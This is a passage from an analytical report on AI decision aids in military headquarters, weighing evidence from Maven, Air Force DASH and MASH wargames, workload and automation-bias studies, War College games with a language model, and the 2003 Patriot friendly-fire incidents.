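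The two numbers may also count different things. "More than 2,000" refers to the staff that the Iraq cell benefited from, which probably includes many people with duties other than choosing targets. The 20 are only the members of the cell and don't include the engineers who developed Maven for the exercises. At least 21 software and AI companies took part in that development, in 90-day cycles of building and testing. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse in changing weather, they worked with the developers to improve it.

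Suppose, for illustration, that only 200 of the people in 2003 did the job that the 20 did in the exercise. The ratio then falls from 100 to 10. If another 80 people elsewhere kept the software and data running for the 20, it falls to 2. Halving the labour would still be a considerable saving, but much smaller than a hundredfold reduction.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because satellites, networks and digital maps improved in the twenty years between the two cells. One of Maven's main benefits to the Army was easy access to satellite images that artillery staffs had previously struggled to get, and a good database might have provided some of that access without machine learning.

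The largest gap is that Probasco does not say what "performance" means. The cells may have matched in targets per hour, minutes per target or something else, and the paper gives no rate of wrong identifications or bad choices. Its purpose was to explain how the Army and its contractors built the system, so those details were outside its scope. The evidence came from interviews and a visit to one development exercise in June 2023. It supports the claim that a small cell could keep up a fast pace in an exercise, which is why Army leaders began to talk about 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, but it does not show that 20 people could have replaced 2,000 in Iraq.

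### The Air Force's timed experiments

The Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, are smaller but easier to interpret. A training squadron from Nellis Air Force Base hosts each two-week sprint at an unclassified site in Las Vegas, which makes it easier for companies to take part. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025) describes the design. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, first work through a simulated scenario with their usual tools. Programmers watch them, write software to help, and keep testing it with them in similar scenarios. The Air Force then compares the results with the software to those from the first run.

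The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, and each of the 2025 sprints covered one of them. The first, which ExecutiveGov (2025) reported in June, was about recognising things the force could act on. DASH 2, in July, was about choosing the best available weapon for a target. This can be slow because the answer may combine weapons on two aircraft with an intelligence aircraft and a data link. Six companies and a team of Air Force programmers took part. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or over 300 per problem.

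Accounts differ on how much faster the machines were. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), one airman said the task took about 10 minutes without help. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, said in the same article that the machines were 16 times faster, which would mean about 38 seconds from a 10-minute baseline. The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reports a time of less than ten seconds, or at least 60 times faster. Major General Robert Claude told journalists, including Breaking Defense (2025), that the machines were about 400 times faster.

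The officials may have been timing different things, such as when the software finished its list and when a battle manager chose from it. The second matters more to a headquarters, since finishing the list sooner doesn't by itself mean the target is hit sooner.

Having 6,000 solutions is also of limited help, because an officer would need more than eight hours to review them at five seconds each. The software ranked its suggestions, so in practice an officer would look at the top few, and the quality of the ranking would matter far more than whether there were 30 options or 300. The tools made errors about as often as people did, so thirty times as many options would include about thirty times as many bad ones. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, although the Air Force said a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent.

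Some of the errors had mundane causes. The tools sometimes failed to recognise a message, and in some experiments they gave wrong answers because nobody had supplied weather information, which a battle manager would consider without being told. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that General Claude expects that for the foreseeable future a person will have to decide whether each plan is viable or needs a little more work.

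The battle managers gained new options as well as speed. One sergeant who would normally have sent a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate a contact began to consider a satellite, which would put no crew in danger. But the same sergeant admitted lacking the training to make full use of other services' equipment. When a tool suggests unfamiliar options, staff may spend some of the time saved in drafting on checking them.

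### What 97 percent measures

DASH 3 was the Nellis test in which software beat people on both speed and viability. The software took under a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for people, and 97 percent of its plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of theirs. The task was to draft a whole sequence of actions. For a bomber, that might include several possible routes to the target, each with different risks and different needs for refuelling, reconnaissance and attacks on air defences. Seven teams of programmers worked with American, Canadian and British operators. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, by Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer, reports the results.

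The 97 percent figure applies only to the best of the seven tools. Henley gives no comparable score for the other teams and doesn't say how many plans either percentage is based on. The top tool probably came first in this single trial partly by luck, so the Air Force should expect it to do somewhat worse next time.

The winning company had also prepared its data carefully, Ohlund told Breaking Defense (2026). The people were often overwhelmed by new information and forgot or misremembered it when they needed it, whereas the best tools retained all of it. Part of the gap therefore came from memory rather than tactical skill. Better memory is still an advantage, because officers in a war would be overloaded too. It would be useful to know how the battle managers would have done with the same tidy spreadsheets, and how the software would have coped with untidy ones.

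Weather was again a weakness because the simulation could not fully include it. People added it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. This tested whether a plan could adapt to bad weather, but not whether the software could work out from a forecast that an airfield might close.

The 97 percent figure is the share of plans that could work. One operator's description of some plans as "about 80% solutions" doesn't contradict it, because that was an impression of how nearly finished those plans were. But finishing a plan reduces the time saved, since "under a minute" is only the time to a draft. If an experienced planner then needs eight minutes to check and complete it, the job takes about nine minutes instead of 19, which saves about half the time rather than 95 percent.

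### The 2026 experiments and allied participation

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three of these decisions in an experiment called MASH. Software from different companies first proposed what could be done about a target, then matched weapons to it, then drafted the full plan. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that one tasking had taken the team 50 to 60 minutes a week earlier, and that with the tool they could do five or six in that time (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*).

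| Experiment | Task | People with their usual tools | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | Choose a weapon for a target | About 10 minutes | Under 10 seconds for a recommendation |
| DASH 3 | Draft a full course of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute for a draft |
| MASH | Propose an action, choose weapons and draft the plan | 50 to 60 minutes | About 10 minutes for a completed tasking |

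The tasks differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, the saving is enormous when someone times only the machine, and about fivefold or sixfold when an officer describes how much work the team completed. Fivefold is probably the better guide to the saving a headquarters would notice.

Even this figure may be too high. Sochia's team had a week of practice between the two measurements, and people usually get faster at a scenario they have seen before. The same problem affects any sprint in which the battle managers work without the tools first and with them later. The Air Force could correct for it by having half the crews start with the software and half without it. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that early trends in MASH resembled the previous results, but the analysis was still under way.

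A later sprint in 2026 put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes the research lead, Elizabeth Frost, as saying that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's "cognitive resources". It gives no figures for speed or quality, so it adds little to the evidence on savings.

All of these results are American, although allies have been involved. Canadian and British operators took part in DASH 3, and four allied countries sent observers to MASH. DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management* (2025) reports that Royal Air Force members also joined a larger experiment at Nellis in November 2025. This suggests interest, but it doesn't show how much time and manpower a smaller army with its own procedures and fewer sensors would save. It might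 save less because it has less data to search, or more because it has fewer people to search it.

### Which savings are well supported

The case that AI saves time and manpower in search and data assembly is strong, and only the size of the saving is in doubt. Much of the testimony comes from people who built or run Maven, but the case doesn't depend on trusting them. A computer can look at more images than the available analysts can, and an officer with everything on one screen no longer has to copy locations between eight systems.

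The best-measured saving is in drafting options. The Air Force found large gains in several experiments with different tasks and companies. Estimates of the gain disagree, at 16 times and 400 times, but even the lower figure is large. The gains depend mainly on someone having put the data into a form the software can use. A company can spend days on this for an experiment, but in a war reports keep arriving in whatever form people send them, and either the staff or another program has to sort them.

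There is less support for the claim that AI saves manpower. The DASH experiments measured how much more the crews could do, but did not test whether a smaller crew could do the same amount. Even if a speed test shows that AI saves hours, a headquarters may not be able to cut posts. If eight officers each save an hour of an eight-hour shift, the total equals one officer's shift, but the headquarters may still need all eight because each knows a different field or covers a different part of the night.

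The evidence is weakest for the claim that faster staff work leads to better results in war, because viability scores don't measure those results. To test the claim, the Air Force could give two staffs the same forces and the same thinking opponent, but give the software to only one. It could then play the battle many times and compare losses, objectives taken and strikes on the wrong target. Ohlund says recent sprints have started to use game theory and problems with no perfect answer, which is a step in that direction.

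## Does faster staff work lighten the commander's load?

A headquarters can count the hours it saves with AI, but that doesn't show whether anyone feels less burdened. To learn that, researchers have to measure workload itself, and none of the usual methods captures all of a commander's load.

### How researchers measure workload

The most common way to measure workload is a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. People rate the mental demand, physical demand and time pressure of a task, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they performed. For each of the 15 possible pairs of these six scales, they then choose the one that added more to the load. A scale's weight is the number of times the person chose it, and the overall score in NASA's manual is the weighted average of the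 ratings.

Suppose an officer has spent an hour approving fire missions. The officer gives 90 out of 100 for time pressure, 80 for mental demand, 70 for effort, 50 for frustration, 40 for performance (where 100 means failure) and 10 for physical demand, and ranks them in that order in the pairs. The weights are then 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the score is:

(5 × 90 + 4 × 80 + 3 × 70 + 2 × 50 + 1 × 40 + 0 × 10) / 15 ≈ 75

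Without the weights the average would be 57, mainly because a desk job involves little physical effort.

*NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) surveyed 550 studies and found the questionnaire fairly easy to use and reliably sensitive to changes in the task. Nearly 10 percent of the papers at CHI, a large conference on how people use computers, still relied on it in 2024, according to *Synthetic TLX* (2026). But people usually fill it in after the task, so an officer who had four quiet hours and ten frantic minutes has to fit both into one rating.

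A single total can also hide a change in the kind of load, a problem that *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) discusses. If software cuts an officer's mental demand from 80 to 50 but raises time pressure from 50 to 80, the unweighted average stays the same. None of the six scales measures responsibility, so an officer who approved forty strikes in an hour with little effort could report a low workload for that hour.

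Another way to measure workload is to give people a second task. An officer might review targets and also press a key whenever a light comes on. Slow or missed presses suggest that the main job leaves little attention to spare. The method doesn't depend on memory, but the extra task adds to the load, and an officer who concentrates on the light may neglect the targets.

Researchers can also record heart rate, brain activity or pupil size without interrupting anyone. These measures respond to emotion and physical exertion as well as to mental work, and their results often don't match. Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and Barber (2014), in *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial*, had 150 people look for threats and changes in a simulated unmanned-vehicle mission. Several measures changed with task difficulty, but no general factor explained them all. Matthews,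 Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload*, warn that different measures may not correspond well, especially for an individual operator. A commander's heart rate may therefore fall after new software arrives even if the mental workload hasn't.

*What do subjective workload scales really measure?* discusses one way around the disagreement, which is to judge a measure by how well it predicts an outcome people care about. A headquarters could test which measure best predicts whether an officer will approve a target that should have been rejected.

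### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation of why taking tasks away from people may not make their work easier. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate what they can and leave the operators an arbitrary collection of tasks that could not be automated. The operators also have to monitor the automatic system and take over if it fails.

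Taking over is hard because, as Fitts's 1951 report noted, people who no longer do a job lose their skill at it and their grasp of the current situation. Bainbridge adds that this grasp takes time to build. Plant operators who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An officer who has to take over from a failed planning tool at 03:00 has no such time to prepare, and needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

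Monitoring is no easier. Experiments going back to 1950 found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Some military work is already like this. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* describes operators who search sonar data for threats on the sea floor and often find none in a whole dataset. An alarm helps, but somebody has to notice when the alarm has failed. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this either, because, as Bainbridge points out, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An officer could likewise sign off a machine's recommendations without taking them in.

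Bainbridge calls the human monitor's job impossible when a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster. The person cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its answer looks acceptable. If the organisation bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear which should prevail when the person and the computer disagree.

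This argument applies well to software that assigns hundreds of weapons in seconds, but less well to software whose output is quick to check, such as a tanker schedule. An officer may also have information that the software lacks, such as news that an airfield has just closed.

Checking is hard in different ways depending on how often the software is wrong. If one plan in five has a serious error, officers have good reason to keep looking, but they spend a lot of time on corrections. If only one in a thousand has one, nearly every check finds nothing, and officers' attention drifts. More accurate software therefore doesn't necessarily make the remaining errors easier to catch.

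A long list of options also creates work, as with the DASH 2 tools that produced over 300 options for each problem. An officer who compares every option with every other makes three comparisons for three options and 45 for ten. Some officers will still solve the problem themselves. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help because the operators still made the decisions, and checking the computer added to their workload.

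Speeding up some staff work may create extra work for other people. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) draws on experience as a staff officer in the Pentagon and the White House and wants agencies to automate much routine staff work, but warns that teams that depend on each other can become poorly coordinated if some become much faster. If the intelligence section updates its estimate every ten minutes and the logistics section does so twice a day, someone has to check whether the plan still holds after each update.

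### What 18 experiments found

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested whether these drawbacks grow as machines take over more of a task. They combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked a system as more automated if it automated a given stage more fully, automated more stages, or automated a later stage, such as deciding rather than analysing. The experiments came from fields such as aviation and process control, and most of the participants were students.

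For each experiment, Onnasch and colleagues ranked the systems by degree of automation and by result. They used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1, to measure how well the two rankings agreed. For workload, +1 would mean that workload always rose with automation, and −1 would mean that it always fell. They then averaged the values across experiments.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
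|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on a second task while it works | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |

With more automation, people did better in routine conditions but understood the situation less well and coped worse when the machine failed. The evidence that they felt their workload was lighter is weaker. Reported workload fell in six of the 12 experiments, rose in two and was unrelated to the level of automation in four, and the average narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The correlations also show only the direction and consistency of an effect, so a small but statistically significant fall in workload counts as much as a large one.

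The trade-off was sharper in six experiments that compared automated analysis with automated choice of action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The second figure is tentative because only two of the six experiments measured it, but it makes sense, since people who no longer have to choose an action can stop following the situation.

Onnasch and colleagues also considered people who use their spare attention to get more done. These people pay less attention to the automated task and may lose track of it. An officer who uses the time saved on one plan to start another may lose track of the first.

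Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the 18 experiments were reasonably chosen, but they consider complex systems different in kind from simple ones, so their doubts about predictions for complex systems apply here too. A headquarters of several hundred people is more complex than a student at a simulator. The averages are therefore a reason to test for these drawbacks in a headquarters, but they don't show how large the drawbacks will be there.

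Some individual experiments do point the same way. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), people ran a simulated air traffic control system that sometimes failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft. Those with less automation dealt with the missed conflicts faster. The military case closest to a targeting cell is *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), in which a computer found and identified targets. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept control of weapon release than when the computer did everything. They also tracked more accurately with either form of automation than by hand, so the results support giving the computer part of the work.

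### Aids for command tasks

The command experiments so far have tested simpler aids than the language models now entering headquarters. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) put 25 students, most of them training as officers, in charge of a simulated convoy while drones searched the route for missiles. The students followed the mission on several large screens, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked. A message or a blinking box appeared only if a student had not looked at an important event, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds.

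The students scored higher with the cues, on a scale that combined the convoy's condition, the time taken and the reporting of late air strikes. The gain was clear only among those who did the trial without cues first. This pattern would fit if cues and practice helped by about the same amount, because practice would add to the gain when the cues came second and cancel it when they came first. With the cues, students did not make their first decision after an interruption significantly sooner, and their pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort, did not change significantly. The experimenters didn't use a workload questionnaire, so the students may have done better while working just as hard.

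A second experiment, reported in *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar, 2026), compared visual cues alone with visual cues plus sound among 35 cadets and student veterans. With sound, participants noticed 64.3 percent of major events before any cue appeared, compared with 45.8 percent without it, and scored about nine points higher out of 100. But they did not seem to decide any faster. The system also gave a cue when someone noticed an event but failed to act, and it did so equally often in both conditions. Jei and colleagues suggest that a future version should recommend what to do. That might speed up decisions, but it would also move the aid from analysis to choice, where Onnasch and colleagues found the sharpest trade-off.

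An aid can improve one part of a job and harm another. *Training SONAR spatial interpretation using virtual reality* describes an earlier 30-minute submarine simulation in which some participants had automated lines to help them interpret other vessels' movements. The lines helped with some judgements, such as classifying a vessel, but lowered situation awareness.

Experiments with newer AI have barely begun to measure whether it reduces workload. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026), in *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations*, asked four Brazilian Air Force image analysts to write a report on a target by hand and then fill in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. They rated the task's mental demand at 6.0 out of 7 and their effort at 5.0. In a separate ten-question test on doctrine, a language model matched the analysts' score of eight and took 7.1 minutes,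 compared with their average of 26.5. The analysts have not yet written the report with the model's help. They might find it easier, or they might spend the time they save checking the model's answers against the manual.

The U.S. Army has not answered this question either. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a tool that simulates a small unit's attack and is meant to find a good plan by trial and error within six hours. Corbett leaves measuring its effect on leaders' "cognitive and time burden" to a future study.

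### A thousand decisions an hour

The Army's hopes for Maven show how a faster tempo can use up the time a tool saves. Leaders want firing units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour. Probasco explains that these include decisions to dismiss targets as well as to choose them. One person working alone would have 3.6 seconds per decision. If 20 people shared the work, as in the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell, each would make 50 decisions an hour, with 72 seconds for each. If every target needed an analyst to confirm it and an officer to approve it, each person would handle 100 targets an hour, with 36 seconds for each.

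The task may be easier than these averages suggest, because many cases can be dismissed quickly. If the 20 people spent 20 seconds on each of 900 obvious cases, they would have nine minutes for each of the other 100. But if one commander had to approve all 100, the commander would be back to 36 seconds each and could be overloaded even though the staff had enough time.

Averages also hide the effect of uneven arrivals. Suppose one officer needs two minutes on average to check a recommendation, and so can handle 30 an hour. Recommendations arrive at random, and most checks are short but a few are long. In the standard model of such a queue, with random arrivals and exponentially distributed checking times, the average time from arrival to the end of the check is:

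T = 1 / (μ − λ)

Here μ is the number the officer can check in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. With 20 arrivals an hour, T is 1/10 of an hour, or 6 minutes.

| Arrivals an hour | Average check | Officer busy | Average time in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 seconds | 40 minutes an hour | 6 minutes |
| 27 | 120 seconds | 54 minutes an hour | 20 minutes |
| 27 | 97 seconds | 44 minutes an hour | 6 minutes |

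A 35 percent rise in recommendations more than triples the delay, even though the officer handling them still has six free minutes an hour. The chance that a recommendation takes more than 20 minutes rises from about 4 percent to 37 percent. A recommendation about a howitzer that moves every 15 minutes may be worthless by then. If 30 or more recommendations arrive each hour, the backlog keeps growing.

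To bring the average delay back to 6 minutes, the officer would have to be able to check 37 targets an hour, cutting the average check from 120 seconds to about 97. The officer would then spend about a fifth less time on each target and still be busier than before. Adding a second officer who works just as carefully would cut the average delay to about 2.5 minutes. Each officer would be busy less than half the time, but if the headquarters removed one for that reason, the average delay would rise back to 20 minutes.

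Real officers, unlike those in this model, hurry when work piles up and deal with urgent cases first. Delays would also be shorter if the checks varied less. But even if every check took exactly two minutes, the average delay would nearly triple, from 4 minutes at 20 arrivals to 11 at 27.

### When tools do relieve people

The number of recommendations reaching the officer doesn't have to rise. If seven of the 27 are duplicates or targets already destroyed, a filter can remove them. The officer is then back to 20 an hour and a 6-minute average without rushing any check. The filter will sometimes discard something important, so someone should check a sample of what it removes. If the same officer checks one discarded item an hour, the average rises by only 40 seconds.

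Fewer manual steps can help too. Bainbridge reports a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues of people who worked with different control systems. Operators had more stress, higher workloads and poorer health when they often had to take actions they couldn't make directly on the interface. An officer who no longer copies coordinates from one system to another avoids some of that strain. But stress was also higher when the process moved fast, so a headquarters that uses its simpler software to raise the tempo could lose the benefit. The study found correlations, so it doesn't prove that either factor caused the stress.

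How much software relieves the commander also depends on when it helps. In experiments by Ephrath and Young, people controlled a simple system better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Bainbridge infers that aids are most useful when workload is high. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*, a paper about a simulator for testing workload, links low workload to frustration and lack of attention. Both points favour adaptive allocation, in which software takes over routine reports during an attack but not on a quiet night.

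A tool can lighten the load only if people are willing to use it. Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko's observation that people left most assignments to a computer when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. An officer who does this loses the help when it is most needed. Practice with the tool under pressure might prevent this, provided the tool is good enough to trust.

Checking and fixing the software's work must also take less time than doing the work by hand. Suppose an officer needs 30 minutes to write a summary, or 10 to check one that software wrote. If the officer has to rewrite one summary in five from scratch, the average is 10 + 30/5 = 16 minutes, a saving of 14. If two in three need rewriting, the officer saves nothing. The officer also needs to write some summaries by hand to stay able to judge them, which takes up part of the saving.

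Even a tool that meets all these conditions gives relief only if the commander limits what the staff takes on. The commander could tell the staff to send up no more than 20 recommendations an hour, with the most urgent first, and let subordinates settle the rest. In a battle, some targets will escape while recommendations wait, and an enemy who accepts less careful checks may fire first. A commander may reasonably decide to sacrifice the staff's rest instead, but then the software has raised the tempo without lightening the load.

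## What happens to judgement when a machine prepares the decision?

Limiting the number of recommendations gives officers time to think about each one, but it doesn't ensure good judgement, because having a machine prepare a decision can also change how people make it.

Suppose the division at the river asks a language model for a crossing plan, and the model recommends the northern of two sites. The plan leaves out the fact that the bridging trucks can't get there before dawn. A rested and competent staff could still miss the mistake for any of four reasons.

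### Four reasons to miss a mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine missed. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system gave no warning. Approving the northern site because the software recommended it would be an error of commission. If the software normally warns of late equipment, failing to check the trucks because no warning has appeared would be an error of omission.

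Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A staff that starts from the northern plan may spend an hour repairing it, perhaps by sending the trucks earlier, and never seriously consider the southern site. This can happen even if nobody trusts the machine, since a plan that a captain sketches on a whiteboard can anchor a staff too. But a language model produces a finished-looking plan within seconds, before anyone has thought about the problem.

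Onnasch and colleagues found that people tend to lose situation awareness as automation increases. This loss affects officers who take over a plan they didn't make. They may know what to do but not what would make the plan fail, such as a poor road or a doubtful assumption.

Skills fade over months or years. An officer who hasn't planned a crossing by hand for two years may no longer see that the truck schedule is impossible. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that a commander's intuition grows through repeated practice, so officers who defer to software stop developing it. They base this on the work of the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, not on measurements of officers' skill. AI could also give officers more practice. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that AI has cut the time it takes to adjudicate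 some wargames from hours to minutes, which would let a class play several in a day. Whether officers learn from the extra games probably depends on how many of the decisions they make themselves.

Automation bias, anchoring and skill loss need different remedies. Telling officers to distrust software may reduce automation bias, but sceptical officers can still anchor on the machine's plan if they see it first, and they can't find its mistakes if they have lost their planning skills.

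### The War College games

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two games in July 2025 in which the U.S. Army War College let officers use a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model ran on a classified network inside Donovan, a system from Scale AI.

On 18 July, a team on a course for theatre-level staffs played a game about the Army's Pacific command. The organisers discouraged using AI at first, but as soon as they permitted it, the team asked Donovan, an AI system, for a solution. The plan looked valid but did not account for limits on resources. The players realised this thirty minutes into the game, but one of them still deferred to Donovan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team was slow to adjust and nearly lost.

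Wilcox and Metcalf see both anchoring and automation bias here. The half-hour delay fits anchoring, although the flaw may have been hard to spot. The remark is clearer evidence of automation bias, because the player preferred the machine's answer to what the team had just learned. But it was one remark by one player, and the account includes no comparison with a team that got an equally flawed plan from a colleague. Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from the two games "anecdotal and experiential".

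In the other game, on 1 July, Army strategists in training proposed U.S. policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. The students left Taiwan out of their proposals, and Donovan's output never mentioned it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models can't reason abductively, by which they mean drawing inferences about a problem with no precedent. They attribute this to the models' design, which relies on patterns in training data.

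The Taiwan case doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Tension over Taiwan has precedents, and any large language model has trained on a great deal of text about it. Donovan and the students both failed to mention something familiar. Asking Donovan what the proposals had left out would have been a simple test.

The general claim is also out of date. Models released since GPT-4o have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, which a system that could only repeat old patterns would not have managed, since the answers could not have been in its training data. Mathematics is easier than war in one important way, because people have no way to check a plan against a deceptive enemy as they would check a proof. Success in mathematics doesn't show that current models would cope with a military surprise, but it does remove the reason for thinking that their design prevents it.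 The War College could find out whether they would cope by repeating its games with a current model, adding an unprecedented event, and comparing the model's suggestions with the officers'.

Old models can still matter in practice because officers have to use whatever the Army buys, which may be a year or two behind the best models. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, criticise Donovan's calculation and geographical reasoning, and say that procurement problems hinder improvement.

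In another Army game, held at the Command and General Staff College in November 2025, AI helped inexperienced planners apply doctrine more deeply, according to Small Wars Journal. This is consistent with the War College account, because novices have the most to gain from software that supplies doctrine but are also the least likely to notice its errors.

### Who follows bad advice?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. The 9,000 participants were adults who were not recruited as soldiers, about 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which they had seven or ten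 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

After answering, most participants received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and the instructions described it either as extensively tested or as still in testing. Some rounds included no advice.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, and their results matched this. After AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Participants also changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested, and less often when they had done well during practice.

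But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, close to the 2.5 expected from random guessing. Someone who does little better than chance has good reason to listen to an adviser, especially a well-tested one. The curve therefore shows who is most willing to take a machine's advice, but doesn't show whether they trust it too much.

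A later study comes closer to measuring that, with participants who are closer to being officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. If we count only rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the estimates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

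Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference. It may, but the cadets also took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar, and they all attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The cadets also scored much higher in the practice rounds, with 77 percent against the civilians' 52. The adjustment should account for some of that gap, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

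The study's finding that cadets ignored good advice about as often as civilians, in 44 and 45 percent of rounds, is probably misleading. The analysis appears to count rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which would produce about 524 rounds with advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to have excluded almost none.

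In both experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice. Many headquarters tools show the recommendation first, which could make automation bias stronger than these results suggest. The experiments also couldn't detect errors of omission, because participants never had the chance to miss something the adviser had failed to mention.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot, a U.S. Army air defence system, shows how these problems can combine in war. Its computer followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, but as with newer software, people had to decide whether to believe how it classified objects. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

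The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have had, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The aircraft also failed to answer an electronic identification signal, most likely because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

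This looks like automation bias, and the training had encouraged it. But the crew had little else to go on. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider air picture. Their poor situation awareness was partly due to this missing information, which a more sceptical crew would also have lacked. There was some loss of skill as well. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills needed to track the airspace "have atrophied".

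After the Tornado was shot down, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that a person would take a second look before anything fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this safeguard failed. Hawley, a psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and the officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its interceptor hit a U.S. Navy F-18. The officer either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or had forgotten, and so didn't expect the order to launch anything.

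Two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft, and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls that rate unacceptable. Yet the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage.

Both judgements are reasonable, because coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. A system that fired on only one friendly sortie in 20,000 would still shoot at about two friendly aircraft while dealing with nine missiles. A headquarters searching thousands of vehicles for a few rocket launchers has the same problem. Its software can classify nearly every vehicle correctly and still be wrong about a large share of those it marks as targets.

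### A lower error rate and more errors

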